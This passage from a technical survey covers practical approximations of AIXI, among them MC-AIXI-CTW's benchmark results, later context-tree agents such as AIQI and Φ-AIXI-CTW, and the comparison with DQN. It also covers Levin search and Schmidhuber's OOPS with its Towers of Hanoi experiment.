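Another weakness of a single tree is that nothing in its input marks whether the next bit belongs to the observation or the reward. The final version of the algorithm, FAC-CTW ("factored action-conditional CTW"), keeps a separate set of trees for each bit of the percept. The cheese maze has nine percept bits and therefore nine context trees. The first uses up to 96 bits of history, the second up to 97 so that it can include the percept bit just predicted, and so on up to 104. The calculation remains exact because the whole mixture is the product of the nine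 separate mixtures.

One simulated future in the cheese maze then takes about 7,300 node updates, and the 500 simulations for a move take about 3.6 million. The time per step depends on the context depth and the size of the percepts but does not grow with the length of the agent's life. Undoing a simulation reverses its updates, which takes about as long as making them.

Veness and colleagues proved that the total expected squared error of this model's predictions grows only logarithmically with the number of steps if the next percept depends only on the last n steps, the rule for it never changes, and the context is deep enough. The average error per step then tends to zero. In the cheese maze, a context of 96 bits covers almost nine steps.

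### Nine test problems

The experiments covered nine tasks, most of them standard small benchmarks whose best policies are fairly easy to calculate from the exact rules. MC-AIXI-CTW had to learn the rules from its own experience.

The smallest task was a row of four cells with a reward in the third. Every observation is the same, so the agent can tell where it is only from its own moves. A 4 × 4 grid poses the same problem on a larger scale. In the cheese maze, several places look alike. In Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the right door, −100 for opening the wrong one and −1 for listening, which reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After one report, opening the door that seems safe gives an average reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two matching reports, that door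 is safe with 97% probability, and the average is about +6.7. In Extended Tiger, the reward for the gold is 30, but the agent starts out seated, can hear the tiger only while sitting and must stand up before it can open a door.

Three tasks were games against an opponent: noughts and crosses against a random player, rock-paper-scissors against a player who always repeats rock after winning with it, and three-card Kuhn poker against a player who uses an equilibrium strategy. The ninth task was a version of Pacman.

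In each task the agent first gathered experience, sometimes acting at random. Veness and colleagues then switched off the random actions and measured its average reward over 5,000 steps. The table shows how much experience and search the agent used to come close to the best possible reward, running on a workstation with two quad-core processors. The last two columns give its average reward per step with ρUCT and with a simpler planner.

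| Task | Steps of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Reward with ρUCT | Reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
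| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The amount of experience is large for such simple tasks. A person playing one hand of Kuhn poker a minute, day and night, would take more than nine years to play five million. The best possible average against this opponent is only 1/18 of a chip per hand, so it takes many hands to distinguish a good strategy from luck. The shorter paper reports that the main difficulty in noughts and crosses was learning not to lose immediately by playing on an occupied square. The agent started without a rule against this and had to learn it from the penalty of 3.

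Veness and colleagues compared the agent with two earlier methods that also learn from the full history. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum published in 1996, grows one suffix tree and splits a leaf when a statistical test shows that the histories in it lead to different rewards. Active-LZ, by Vivek Farias and colleagues, predicts with a scheme related to the Lempel–Ziv compression used in zip files. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or outperformed both on every task where the comparison was possible. U-Tree did well on most tasks, but its tests were so slow that 50,000 steps could take up to two days. Active-LZ improved steadily but needed much more experience. On rock-paper-scissors, according to the shorter paper, it was still below the best possible reward after 100 million steps, while MC-AIXI-CTW had reached it within one million. Active-LZ could not run on noughts and crosses because it has to list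 every possible percept at each step.

The comparison has two weak points. No public version of U-Tree existed, so Veness and colleagues wrote and tuned their own. The three agents also had equal experience but unequal computing time, and neither rival searches before acting. The search's computing demands mattered again when *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) compared MC-AIXI-CTW with a newer CTW agent that does not search. The newer agent did better when computation was limited.

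### How much the tree search contributed

The simpler planner in the table uses the same learned model and number of simulations as ρUCT, but builds no tree. For each possible first action, it simulates many futures in which all later actions are random, and takes the action with the best average. On most tasks its results nearly match ρUCT's. The difference is modest in rock-paper-scissors and large only in Extended Tiger.

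The gap comes from the rules of Extended Tiger. An agent that has listened long enough to be sure where the tiger is must stand up before it can open a door. The simpler planner estimates the value of standing up by simulating random actions afterwards. A randomly chosen door hides the tiger half the time, for an average of (30 − 100) / 2 = −35, so the planner rates standing up very poorly. Its average of −0.97 is close to the −1 per step that an agent would get by staying in the chair and listening forever. In the original Tiger, opening a door is a single action, so the planner can estimate its value without relying on good choices later.

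Veness and colleagues attribute the similar results to their modest choice of tasks, in which an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for CTW than for ρUCT. They show that an exact Bayesian mixture over a huge number of simple models can learn small environments from scratch. They provide little evidence of how well sampled search replaces expectimax when long plans matter, because only one task required long plans.

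### Pacman

The Pacman task was far larger than the others, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent had to move through a 17 × 17 maze whose layout it did not know, eat food pellets and avoid four ghosts. Each 16-bit observation showed the walls around the agent's cell, whether a ghost or food was in its direct line of sight in each of the four directions, whether there was food within two, three or four cells, and whether a power pill was in effect. The agent lost 1 point for each step, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught. It gained 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze.

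Nobody knows the best possible score for this version of Pac-Man, so the results show that the agent improved but not how far it was from the optimum. The agent's average reward rose with experience, up to 250,000 steps, and with the number of simulations, from 500 to 5,000 per move. It learned to avoid running into walls, to find food using its limited observations and to run away from ghosts chasing it. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight.

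The agent's short memory and planning horizon may explain its trouble in corridors. A step of Pacman takes 26 bits, so a context of about 100 bits reaches back less than five steps, and the agent planned only four steps ahead. In a long corridor, neither would reach anything that distinguishes one direction from the other. The failure to chase ghosts is harder to judge. The published list of rewards includes nothing for eating a ghost, so chasing one would help only indirectly.

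### What remains of AIXI

Veness and colleagues set their agent's formula beside AIXI's. The planning part is the same, and the difference lies in the mixture of environments:

AIXI: Σ(ρ) 2^(−K(ρ)) × ρ(percepts | actions), over a class that includes every computable environment ρ;

MC-AIXI-CTW: Σ(M) 2^(−Γ(M)) × Pr(percepts | M, actions), over every set M of suffix trees up to the maximum depth.

Like AIXI, the agent learns by exact Bayesian updating, prefers simple hypotheses and works from the whole history instead of a ready-made description of the current state. The same program handled all nine tasks, although Veness and colleagues chose the encoding, context depth, horizon and exploration rate for each one.

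But simplicity means something different for suffix trees than for programs. Consider an environment in which each bit repeats the one 20 places earlier. A short program can express this rule, so AIXI's prior gives it a high weight. A suffix tree has to branch on the 19 more recent bits before it reaches the twentieth, so it needs 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million. Encoding the tree takes around two million bits, and the agent has to learn the same rule separately at every leaf it encounters.

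AIXI's theoretical guarantees carry over only in part to MC-AIXI-CTW. Hutter showed that a Bayesian agent approaches the best possible average reward in some narrower classes of environment. These include environments that follow a fixed rule depending only on the last n steps and in which no mistake is permanent, as long as the list of hypotheses is countable. Veness and colleagues use this result to support their agent, but they admit that the argument is not completely rigorous. Their list is not countable, because each KT estimator covers a continuous range of probabilities. The theorem also assumes an agent that plans to the end of its life, while MC-AIXI-CTW looks at most 12 steps ahead.

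### The limitations the paper names

Veness and colleagues list two main limitations, one of which is the restricted set of hypotheses. The agent will do badly in any environment that a suffix tree of limited depth cannot predict, and if the right tree is large, it will need a prohibitive amount of experience. They wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or audio. Even a black-and-white picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 bits, more than ten times the maximum context in the experiments, and a picture shifted by one pixel is a different context to a suffix tree.

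"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" suggests several ways to widen the agent's set of hypotheses. The trees could ask other yes-or-no questions about the history instead of reading off the latest bits. Two mixtures can also be averaged into a new one that covers the hypotheses of both, so better models could be added without giving up the Bayesian framework. The paper also tested a planner that replaced the random moves at the end of each simulation with moves a CTW model had learned from earlier searches, which clearly improved results in the cheese maze.

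The other limitation is exploration. ρUCT explores for the same reason as AIXI, but only if the benefit arrives within its horizon. On the machine where button B might pay three coins, an agent that plans a single press ahead will never try B, however long it runs. The agent could not search nearly far enough ahead to avoid this problem.

Veness and colleagues therefore added random exploration. At step t of the learning phase, the agent takes a random action with probability εγᵗ, where ε is close to 1 and γ is slightly below 1. In the cheese maze, nearly every early move was random, and about 37% still were after 10,000 steps. In Pacman, the share took 100,000 steps to fall that far. This worked on the test problems, where a mistake lost only a few points and the agent could always try again. Random exploration replaces AIXI's own way of deciding when to experiment, and it would be a poor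 substitute where one wrong action does permanent damage.

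## AIXI approximations after 2011

In early 2012, Hutter wrote that it would be sensational if one algorithm learned hundreds of 1980s arcade games purely by trial and error, and that this seemed feasible for a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW. Within three years a single algorithm had learned 49 such games, but it used a neural network rather than a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW. Researchers have kept building approximations of AIXI since then, but most of their test problems are about as small as the mazes and card games used to test the first one.

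### Predicting returns instead of simulating

When MC-AIXI-CTW simulates possible futures, the errors of its learned model accumulate with each step. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time gets a whole 80-step sequence right only 45% of the time. Veness, Bellemare and colleagues (2014) introduced a method that avoids this simulation in *Compress and Control*.

The agent predicts the return, which is the total reward over a fixed number of future steps. It groups past screens by the action that followed and the return that resulted, and trains a separate data-compression model on each group. The better a group's model compresses a new screen, the more likely the screen is to belong to that group. Suppose moving up in the video game Pong has led equally often to winning the next point (a return of 1) and to losing it (−1). The current screen takes 100 bits to encode with the model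 for wins and 102 bits with the model for losses, so it is four times as probable under the model for wins. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.8 for a win and 0.2 for a loss, so the expected return of moving up is 0.6. The agent does the same for the other actions and picks the one with the highest expected return, apart from occasional random moves.

Veness and colleagues tested the method on Atari 2600 games. The agent chose an action 15 times a second, and the return covered the next 80 steps, or about five seconds. Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so scores range from −21 to 21. The table shows the average scores of three simple compression models at the end of two million steps, or 37 hours of play.

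| Compression model | Average Pong score |
|---|---|
| Counts of the image patches seen in each region of the screen | 3.29 |
| Lempel–Ziv, the method behind zip files | −0.09 |
| Logistic regression that predicts each pixel from its neighbours | −17.87 |

An agent using SkipCTS, a relative of CTW with contexts designed for Atari screens, came close to perfect play in Pong and reached competitive scores in Freeway and Q*bert. Veness and colleagues then used the same model to simulate futures for a tree search. Their best agent of this kind used far more computation, but it scored no higher than −14 in Pong and played the other two games no better than at random. The difference in results came from how the agents used the model.

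The method needs a separate model for every possible return, which is manageable in Pong but not in games with large and varied scores. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would need changes before anyone could apply it to the full set of Atari games. They also left open whether it has any formal connection to AIXI.

Yegon Kim and Juho Lee established such a connection for a similar agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). AIQI, short for "Universal AI with Q-Induction", replaces AIXI's mixture of environments with a mixture of hypotheses about its own returns. AIQI-CTW is a computable version that uses context trees. It writes past returns into the history as extra bits, and the trees learn to predict those bits from the history and the latest action. The agent uses these predictions to calculate the probability of every possible return for each action, then takes the action with the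 highest average return.

An agent cannot compute a return until its last reward arrives. If returns cover four steps, for example, the return for step 10 includes the rewards from steps 10 to 13. AIQI-CTW therefore keeps four predictors in this case and uses them in turn. The predictor used at step 14 was also used at steps 2, 6 and 10, and by step 14 all the rewards in the returns for those steps have arrived.

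Kim and Lee prove that AIQI, with suitable settings, eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible value. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true distribution of its own returns. This condition is hard to meet because the returns depend on the agent's behaviour, which depends on its predictions. Context trees are not guaranteed to meet it.

AIQI also lacks AIXI's ability to plan with a model of its environment. Consider a game in which pressing button 1 several times in a row pays 1 coin, stopping partway pays nothing, and starting with any other button pays a small fixed amount. If AIQI learns from records of a player who usually stopped partway, it will predict a low return for button 1 and avoid it. An agent with a model of the game could work out that finishing the sequence pays more.

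Kim and Lee compared AIQI-CTW with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the original tasks, with eight random seeds each. To keep the running time manageable, they gave MC-AIXI-CTW much less experience and less search than in the original experiments.

| Task | MC-AIXI-CTW, original experiments | MC-AIXI-CTW, 2026 test | AIQI-CTW, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 steps, 5,000 simulations per move | 5,000 steps, 200 simulations per move | 100,000 steps, no simulations |
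| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 steps, 250 simulations per move | 5,000 steps, 200 simulations per move | 100,000 steps, no simulations |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 steps, 500 simulations per move | 5,000 steps, 40 simulations per move | 100,000 steps, no simulations |

AIQI-CTW earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time on all three tasks, which were also used in the journal version of the MC-AIXI-CTW paper fifteen years earlier. Kim and Lee present the results as learning curves, without a table of scores, and note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The test is therefore good evidence that AIQI-CTW learns faster when computation is limited, but not that it can learn anything MC-AIXI-CTW cannot.

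### Better questions about the history

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) introduces Φ-AIXI-CTW, one of the extensions suggested in the MC-AIXI-CTW paper. Its trees can branch on broader yes-or-no questions about the history. A program generates a large pool of questions from human-written templates, and a selection step keeps the ones that help predict reward. A version of CTW then computes the exact Bayesian mixture over all the trees that these questions can form. The planner is still ρUCT.

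Their main test was controlling an epidemic on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 links, taken from a dataset of email contacts. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered. At each step the agent sees a positive test, a negative test or no test for everyone. One observation takes at least about 1,800 bits, while the contexts in the original MC-AIXI-CTW experiments covered roughly 100 bits. The agent can do nothing, vaccinate some people or quarantine some for one step, starting with the most central. It loses reward for every positive test and every intervention, and gains 2 points per person if the epidemic ends.

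The pool contained 1,489 questions, such as whether the observed infection rate in part of the network was above a certain level, or how often the agent had recently taken a given action. With a weak vaccine, the agent learned to quarantine people at almost every step, which ended the epidemic quickly. With a strong vaccine, it vaccinated at almost every step and quarantined only occasionally. The agent never learned that vaccinating the same person more than twice has no further benefit. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that the pool did not contain enough information to isolate this fact.

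Φ-AIXI-CTW beat two older methods that build decision trees from the same questions, neither of which improved with experience. It also matched or beat them on four small tasks. Yang-Zhao and colleagues did not compare it with deep learning. When they replaced its selection step with random forests, a standard method, the agent did not learn and its average reward fell.

More experience cannot make up for the lack of a suitable model in an agent's pool. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) therefore lets a human expert supply new models while the agent is running. A new model has no record of predictions from which to set its weight, so the paper's agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, treats it as if it had predicted exactly as well as the whole mixture of models up to that point.

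If two models start with equal weights and accumulate log losses of 99 and 105 bits, their weights become 98.5% and 1.5%. A new model starts with the average weight of the existing models, so after rescaling it has a third of the total. If it had instead replaced the worse model and inherited its weight, it would have started at 1.5% and taken much longer to gain a large weight, even if it predicted well. Yang-Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's total squared error in estimating future reward, compared with the best available sequence of models, grows only with the number of switches in that sequence and the logarithm of the number of models.

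The tests used rock-paper-scissors, a simplified taxi game on a 2 × 5 grid and the epidemic, with five random seeds each. Every 4,000 steps, a program rather than a person replaced the lowest-weighted model with a new one. The share of useful questions in the new models started at 5% and rose in steps of five percentage points. In the taxi game and the epidemic, the agent's reward stayed flat until useful models arrived and then rose. The agent adapted faster than a version in which new models inherited the weight of the ones they replaced, especially in the taxi game. On rock-paper-scissors, which needs only two questions, the older U-Tree method was more stable.

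Yang-Zhao and colleagues concede that the method places a "huge burden" of learning on the human expert. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adapts the agent to settings with several agents and suggests that an automatic process for constructing features could supply the new models in place of the expert.

### AIXI's variants in small mazes

Jan Leike's results on bad priors raised the question of how AIXI compares with agents that explore more. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) tested several such agents in mazes, mostly on a 10 × 10 grid. One tile gives the agent 100 points with probability 0.75. The agent loses one point for other steps and 10 for bumping into a wall, and it sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. Aslanides and colleagues stress that these agents are models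 of rational behaviour and are not meant to be practical.

Even a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of tile has 2³⁶ possible layouts, or about 69 billion, so a mixture over all possible mazes was too large to hold in memory. One version of the agent therefore already knew the layout and had 100 hypotheses about where the reward was. The other kept a separate estimate for each tile. The second version received more reward because it had more to learn and so kept exploring. In *AIXIJS*, the thesis that introduced the software, Aslanides (2016) had found that the second version received less reward, and attributed this to the same extra exploration.

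The planner looked only six steps ahead, which distorted the comparison between agents. Thompson sampling, one of the usual remedies for AIXI's lack of exploration, did worse in the maze than the approximation of AIXI. If the hypothesis the Thompson sampling agent was acting on put the reward more than six steps away, the planner could not find the reward, and the agent did nothing useful. The gap narrowed with a horizon of ten steps and the same computing time per move for both agents. The experiments discounted rewards by 1% per step, so a planner would have to look about 300 steps ahead to cover 95% of the value of a steady reward.

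### Deep reinforcement learning on Atari

In December 2013, less than two years after Hutter's forecast, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), which combines a neural network with reinforcement learning. DQN estimates the future reward of each action from the last few screens. It has no model of the game and does not search. It beat all earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. In February 2015 the group reported in *Nature* that one network design, with the same settings for every game, had learned 49 games from the screen and the score. In more than half of them it reached over 75% of a professional games tester's score.

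Compress and Control appeared between these two results and reported scores for three games. Its best version played Pong almost perfectly, so the methods differed mainly in how many games each could handle. Veness and colleagues plotted DQN's scores next to their own, but only as an illustration, because the training conditions differed.

Some of the same people worked on both approaches. David Silver, a co-author of the MC-AIXI-CTW paper, also co-authored both DQN papers and led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Joel Veness, the first author of the MC-AIXI-CTW paper, and Marc Bellemare, a co-author of *Compress and Control*, co-authored the 2015 DQN paper.

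### Why the approximations stayed small

One possible explanation is the amount of computation needed to search before every move. In the maze experiments, the worst-case computation per move is the number of simulations times the horizon, the number of hypotheses and the number of actions, or 600 × 6 × 100 × 5 = 1.8 million. Both agents that predict returns did better with less computation. But AlphaGo also ran a tree search before every move, and it worked because the rules of Go gave it an exact simulator. The failed SkipCTS search in Pong suggests that searching with an inaccurate learned model was the greater problem. Removing the search did not always lead to tests on larger tasks either, since Kim and Lee tested AIQI-CTW only on three small ones.

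Another explanation is that context trees need a lot of experience, because what the agent learns in one context does not carry over to similar ones. An Atari screen has 160 × 210 pixels of 7 bits each, or 235,200 bits, and a context of 100 bits covers only 14 of those pixels. Memory is not the obstacle, because a context tree adds nodes only for contexts it has met, as Veness and colleagues showed in 2010. In their cheese maze, 2,500 steps create at most a couple of million nodes, while a full tree would have more than 10²⁹.

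The 2015 version of DQN, however, trained for 50 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play, compared with 37 hours for Compress and Control. An update to a neural network changes weights that the network uses for every screen, so what it learns about one position of the ball also affects its estimates for nearby positions, whereas a CTW update changes only the counters along one path in each tree.

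The evidence best supports a third explanation, that the agents could not learn their own features. The same basic algorithm, CTW, could handle an epidemic among 1,133 people when given suitable features, but learned nothing when a poorer method selected them. DynamicHedgeAIXI made no progress in its harder tests until someone else supplied useful models. SkipCTS did well in Pong with contexts that people had designed for Atari. In each case, people supplied what a deep network would have learned for itself. Aslanides and colleagues also credit the success of deep reinforcement learning largely to networks that learn useful abstract features from raw input. A later proposal would replace the context trees with a language model, which has already learned such features.

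Compress and Control won about half of its Pong games with crude counts of image patches, so features do not explain everything. But Pong is one of the simplest Atari games, and the method also needed a separate model for each return, which kept it from being run on the full set.

Little effort went into this line of work. Aslanides wrote AIXIjs, the browser-based software for the maze experiments, in eight months as a master's project. Yang-Zhao and colleagues ran their 2022 experiments on a single 12-core computer. Kim and Lee adapted their code from a public Python version of MC-AIXI-CTW. Aslanides and colleagues wrote in 2017 that, apart from those with the original agent, theirs were the only non-trivial experiments on AIXI.

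It is hard to tell how much of this was a cause and how much a result. Researchers had good reason to move to neural networks once these were learning dozens of games, and nobody has tested what a large team with a large computing budget could do with context trees. *Compress and Control* is the closest to such a test. Most of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, where DQN was already running, and they had both methods available. It reported results for three games, and the DQN paper reported results for 49 three months later.

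## Levin search and the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

AIXI and its approximations have to learn how an unknown environment works. Many problems are easier in one respect, because a computer can quickly check whether a proposed answer is right. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check takes almost no time. Leonid Levin published a universal method for such problems in 1973. He recalls being excited by Kolmogorov's work at the time, and noticing that constructions like those behind Kolmogorov complexity also give an algorithm that is optimal, up to a constant factor, for any search problem.

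### Sharing time among all programs

Suppose two algorithms might solve a problem and nobody knows which is faster. The short guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives the example of searching a game tree breadth-first or depth-first. A computer that runs both at half speed takes at most twice as long as the faster algorithm would alone.

Levin search does the same with all possible programs. Infinitely many programs cannot have equal shares of the time, so a program of ℓ bits gets a share of 2^(−ℓ). No program in the list is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the shares add up to at most one. On an ordinary computer, the search proceeds in rounds:

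1. Set a time limit of T steps for the round.
2. Run each program for at most T × 2^(−ℓ) steps and check its output.
3. If no output is correct, double T and start again.

With T = 1,024, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps, a 10-bit program gets one, and longer programs don't run until later rounds. The halting problem doesn't obstruct the search, because every program is stopped when it has used up its steps. Of the three barriers, Levin search faces only the amount of computation.

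### The bound and its constant

Suppose a program of ℓ bits solves the problem in t steps, including the time to check the answer. Since it gets a share of 2^(−ℓ), it finishes by the time the whole search has taken

2^ℓ × t steps.

This bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the program with the smallest product gives the tightest bound. A program one bit longer improves the bound only if it runs in less than half the time.

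Working in rounds adds a small factor. The successful round is the first in which T reaches 2^ℓ × t, so T is less than twice that. The earlier rounds together take less time than the last one, so the total is less than 4 × 2^ℓ × t. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives a factor of 2, but its calculation assumes that the program finishes exactly when its time runs out.

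Suppose a program needs a million steps, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. If the program is 20 bits long, 2^ℓ is about a million and the search takes up to 10¹² steps, or 17 minutes. If it is 60 bits long, which is less than eight characters of text, 2^ℓ is about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ and the search takes up to 37 million years.

The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program and not on the size of the problem. If a 60-bit program factors n-digit numbers in n³ steps, Levin search does so in at most 2⁶⁰ × n³ steps, which is equally fast if only growth rates are compared. Whether P equals NP is an open question, but if it does, Levin search already finds solutions to every NP problem in polynomial time, wherever they exist. However, the search does not keep the program it found, so the factor applies again to every new number it factors.

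A cleverer search could avoid Levin's factor only by using knowledge of the problem. In *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) studies searches that learn about a candidate program only from its score, which is how much of a target sequence it reproduces. In one example, the program contains k unknown binary choices, and the score stays at zero until all of them are right. A search by score needs about 2^k / 2 attempts on average, or about 524,000 for k = 20, although a few lines of arithmetic on the first output reveal all the choices. Silva proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge built into such a search saves at most one bit of searching. With no built-in knowledge, the worst case comes close to Levin's factor.

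### How OOPS reuses earlier solutions

Earlier solutions are one source of such knowledge. According to Chedid, Solomonoff proposed in 1985 writing new programs as lists of references to old ones. If a 7-bit reference replaces a 40-bit routine, the program is 33 bits shorter and the bound on the search time falls by a factor of almost nine billion. Schmidhuber (2002), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, turned this idea into a complete method, OOPS, for solving a sequence of tasks. He also quotes Levin's remark on large constants: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite."

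A program in OOPS is a series of instructions from a fixed list, each with a probability. The product of these probabilities, P, replaces 2^(−ℓ) as the program's share of time. An instruction with a probability of 1/73 therefore counts as about 6.2 bits of program length.

OOPS runs each program while still writing it. When execution reaches the end of the code, OOPS adds an instruction and continues. When a program makes an error or uses up its time, OOPS undoes its effects, goes back to the latest choice of instruction and tries another.

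Once a program solves the current task, OOPS freezes it. Nothing can change the frozen code, but later programs can call it or run an edited copy. A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that come after it, and so redirect the rest of the search.

For each new task, OOPS spends half its time on the latest successful program and extensions of it, and half on fresh programs. It tests the extensions only on the new task, because on earlier tasks the old code finishes before execution reaches the added instructions. Fresh programs have to solve all the tasks so far, unless the user wants a solution only to the latest one.

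### What the guarantee covers

Schmidhuber calls a search n-bias-optimal if, in any total time T, it solves every problem that some program p with probability P(p) solves within time P(p) × T / n. By Schmidhuber's count, OOPS is 8-bias-optimal, so if a program with probability P solves the current tasks in t steps, OOPS finds a solution within 8 × t / P steps. The split between old and fresh code, the doubling of the time limit and the undoing of failed programs each contribute a factor of 2. Doubling can slow the search by a factor of 4, as in Levin search, so the strict figure is 16. Schmidhuber expected the total slowdown on real hardware to be less than a factor of 100.

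The guarantee is relative to the instructions, their starting probabilities and the code already frozen. If every good solution is improbable under these, t / P is enormous, and OOPS may be useless even though it is near-optimal. OOPS does not invent easier tasks to practise on, and Schmidhuber warns that a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer to solve than the final task alone. Frozen code becomes harder to find and reuse as more of it accumulates. The guarantee also requires an environment that the search can reset after each failed attempt, which is possible with a simulated robot arm but not a real one.

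OOPS also does not predict what future tasks will be like. Schmidhuber imagines two boxes. In round n, the left one contains 100n francs and the right one 2ⁿ. For nine rounds the left box is better, so a good search settles on "open the left box". In round ten the right box holds 1,024 francs and the left 1,000. A good learner should predict this change, but nothing in OOPS leads it to do so.

### The Towers of Hanoi experiment

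Schmidhuber implemented OOPS in about a dozen pages of C and ran it on a 1.5 GHz personal computer, whereas AIXItl and the Gödel machine, his later proposal for a program that rewrites itself, are purely theoretical designs.

The main test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player transfers a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. Schmidhuber reports that earlier learning systems had managed up to five disks, and that planning programs of the time tended to fail above 15. Unlike those systems, which searched for the moves directly, OOPS searched for a program that generates them.

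The starting language had 73 instructions. Most were general operations on stacks of numbers, such as adding, copying, jumping and calling a function. Five were specific to the tasks, including one that moves a disk and two that swap the roles of the pegs.

With the Hanoi tasks alone, OOPS did not get beyond three disks in a week. Schmidhuber therefore first gave it an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos for every n up to 30. Both tasks have short recursive solutions, meaning procedures that call themselves on a smaller case.

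| Time since start | Result |
|---|---|
| Under 1 second | Ones and twos for n = 1 |
| About 1 minute | Ones and twos up to n = 3 |
| About 1 hour | Ones and twos up to n = 5 |
| 0.3 days | A program for ones and twos of any length, found at n = 6 |
| 0.3 days, less than 1 millisecond after the last ones-and-twos case | Hanoi with one disk |
| More than 1 day | Hanoi with two disks |
| About 3 days | Hanoi with three disks, by a program that works for any number |
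| About 4 days | Hanoi with up to 30 disks |

The early solutions for ones and twos were increasingly long programs that worked only for the cases tested so far. At n = 6, finding a new five-instruction program that solved every case took less search than finding another program of that kind. The remaining 24 cases then took about 20 milliseconds.

The Hanoi program has ten instructions. The last seven build the recursive procedure, which swaps two pegs, calls itself, moves a disk, swaps two pegs and calls itself again. The first three raise the probabilities of the instructions used in the ones-and-twos program. This increase made the whole program about 2,000 times more probable than the last seven instructions would have been without the increase. Schmidhuber estimates that the search would otherwise have taken several years.

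### How much Schmidhuber supplied

The gain of a factor of 2,000 amounts to 11 bits, far less than the hand-written parts of the language contributed. Schmidhuber had written three of the 73 instructions as ready-made pieces of recursion. One starts a procedure that stops if n is zero and otherwise lowers n by one, another makes the procedure call itself, and the last completes the procedure and runs it. The Hanoi program uses these instructions four times in total. Replacing them with basic instructions takes 36 instructions, which adds about 200 bits at the starting probabilities. A more compact version may exist, but even ten extra instructions would have made the search more than 10¹⁸ times longer.

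Schmidhuber calculates that if the language had contained only the seven instructions needed for the recursive part, OOPS could have solved the ten-disk puzzle within an hour, without first solving any easier task.

Even the help from the easier task depended on choices made by hand. Before the Hanoi tasks, Schmidhuber raised the probabilities of six instructions, including the one that lets a program favour the instructions of an earlier solution. By the same arithmetic, without this change a program that drew on the earlier solution would have been at least 50 times less probable than one that wrote the seven recursive instructions directly, so the easier task would not have helped. Schmidhuber also chose that task to introduce recursion, knowing that Hanoi has a recursive solution.

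The experiment therefore shows that reuse works in OOPS and that the search can find a general program from a few small cases, but it is weak evidence that OOPS could build up abilities from a neutral starting point. The Hanoi program did not call the earlier solution or edit a copy of it, so the experiment did not test these two forms of reuse. Schmidhuber says the aim was to illustrate the method, and describes most of these choices as prior knowledge.

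### Search guided by neural networks

In later systems, neural networks supply the probabilities, and some of these systems keep a version of Levin's guarantee. In *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) introduced Levin tree search for puzzles with a fixed set of moves. It explores positions in order of depth divided by probability, so it reaches a solution of depth d and probability π after at most d / π positions. By contrast, a search that follows probability alone can get stuck on an infinite path. Guided by a trained network, Levin tree search was competitive with a leading general-purpose planner on 1,000 levels of the puzzle game Sokoban. In *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024), the search also starts from intermediate positions and keeps a formal bound. In the best case, four good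 starting points reduce 10¹² steps to the order of 4,000. In *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026) train a network to choose those points.

*DreamCoder* (2020) also builds a library of routines from its earlier solutions, and it tests programs in decreasing order of the probability that a network gives them. At most 1/q programs can have a probability of q or more, so it reaches a program of probability q within 1/q tests, but this does not limit how long each test takes.

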